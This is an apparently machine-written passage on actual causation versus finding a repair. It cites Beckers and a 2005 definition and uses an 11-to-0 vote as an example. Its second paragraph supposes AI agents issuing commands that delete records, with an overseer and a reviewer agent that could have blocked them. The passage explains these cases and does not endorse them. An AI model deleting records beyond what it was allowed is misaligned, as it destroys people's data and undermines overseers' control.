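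Looking for the cause of a failure and looking for a repair can give different answers, because an actual cause explains one past event, while a repair has to work in future events. Beckers places actual causes between two kinds of explanation that guide action. One specifies conditions that guarantee an outcome, and the other specifies a change that would have prevented it. Each vote in the 11 to 0 decision is a cause under the 2005 definition, even though changing any single vote would not have changed the outcome.

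In the example of the two delete commands, the second agent caused no loss, so its degree of responsibility is 0. But if an overseer corrected only the first agent, the second would delete the next set of records. The best fix may even involve an agent that did nothing wrong. For example, a reviewer that followed its instructions could have stopped both commands if those instructions had covered deletions.
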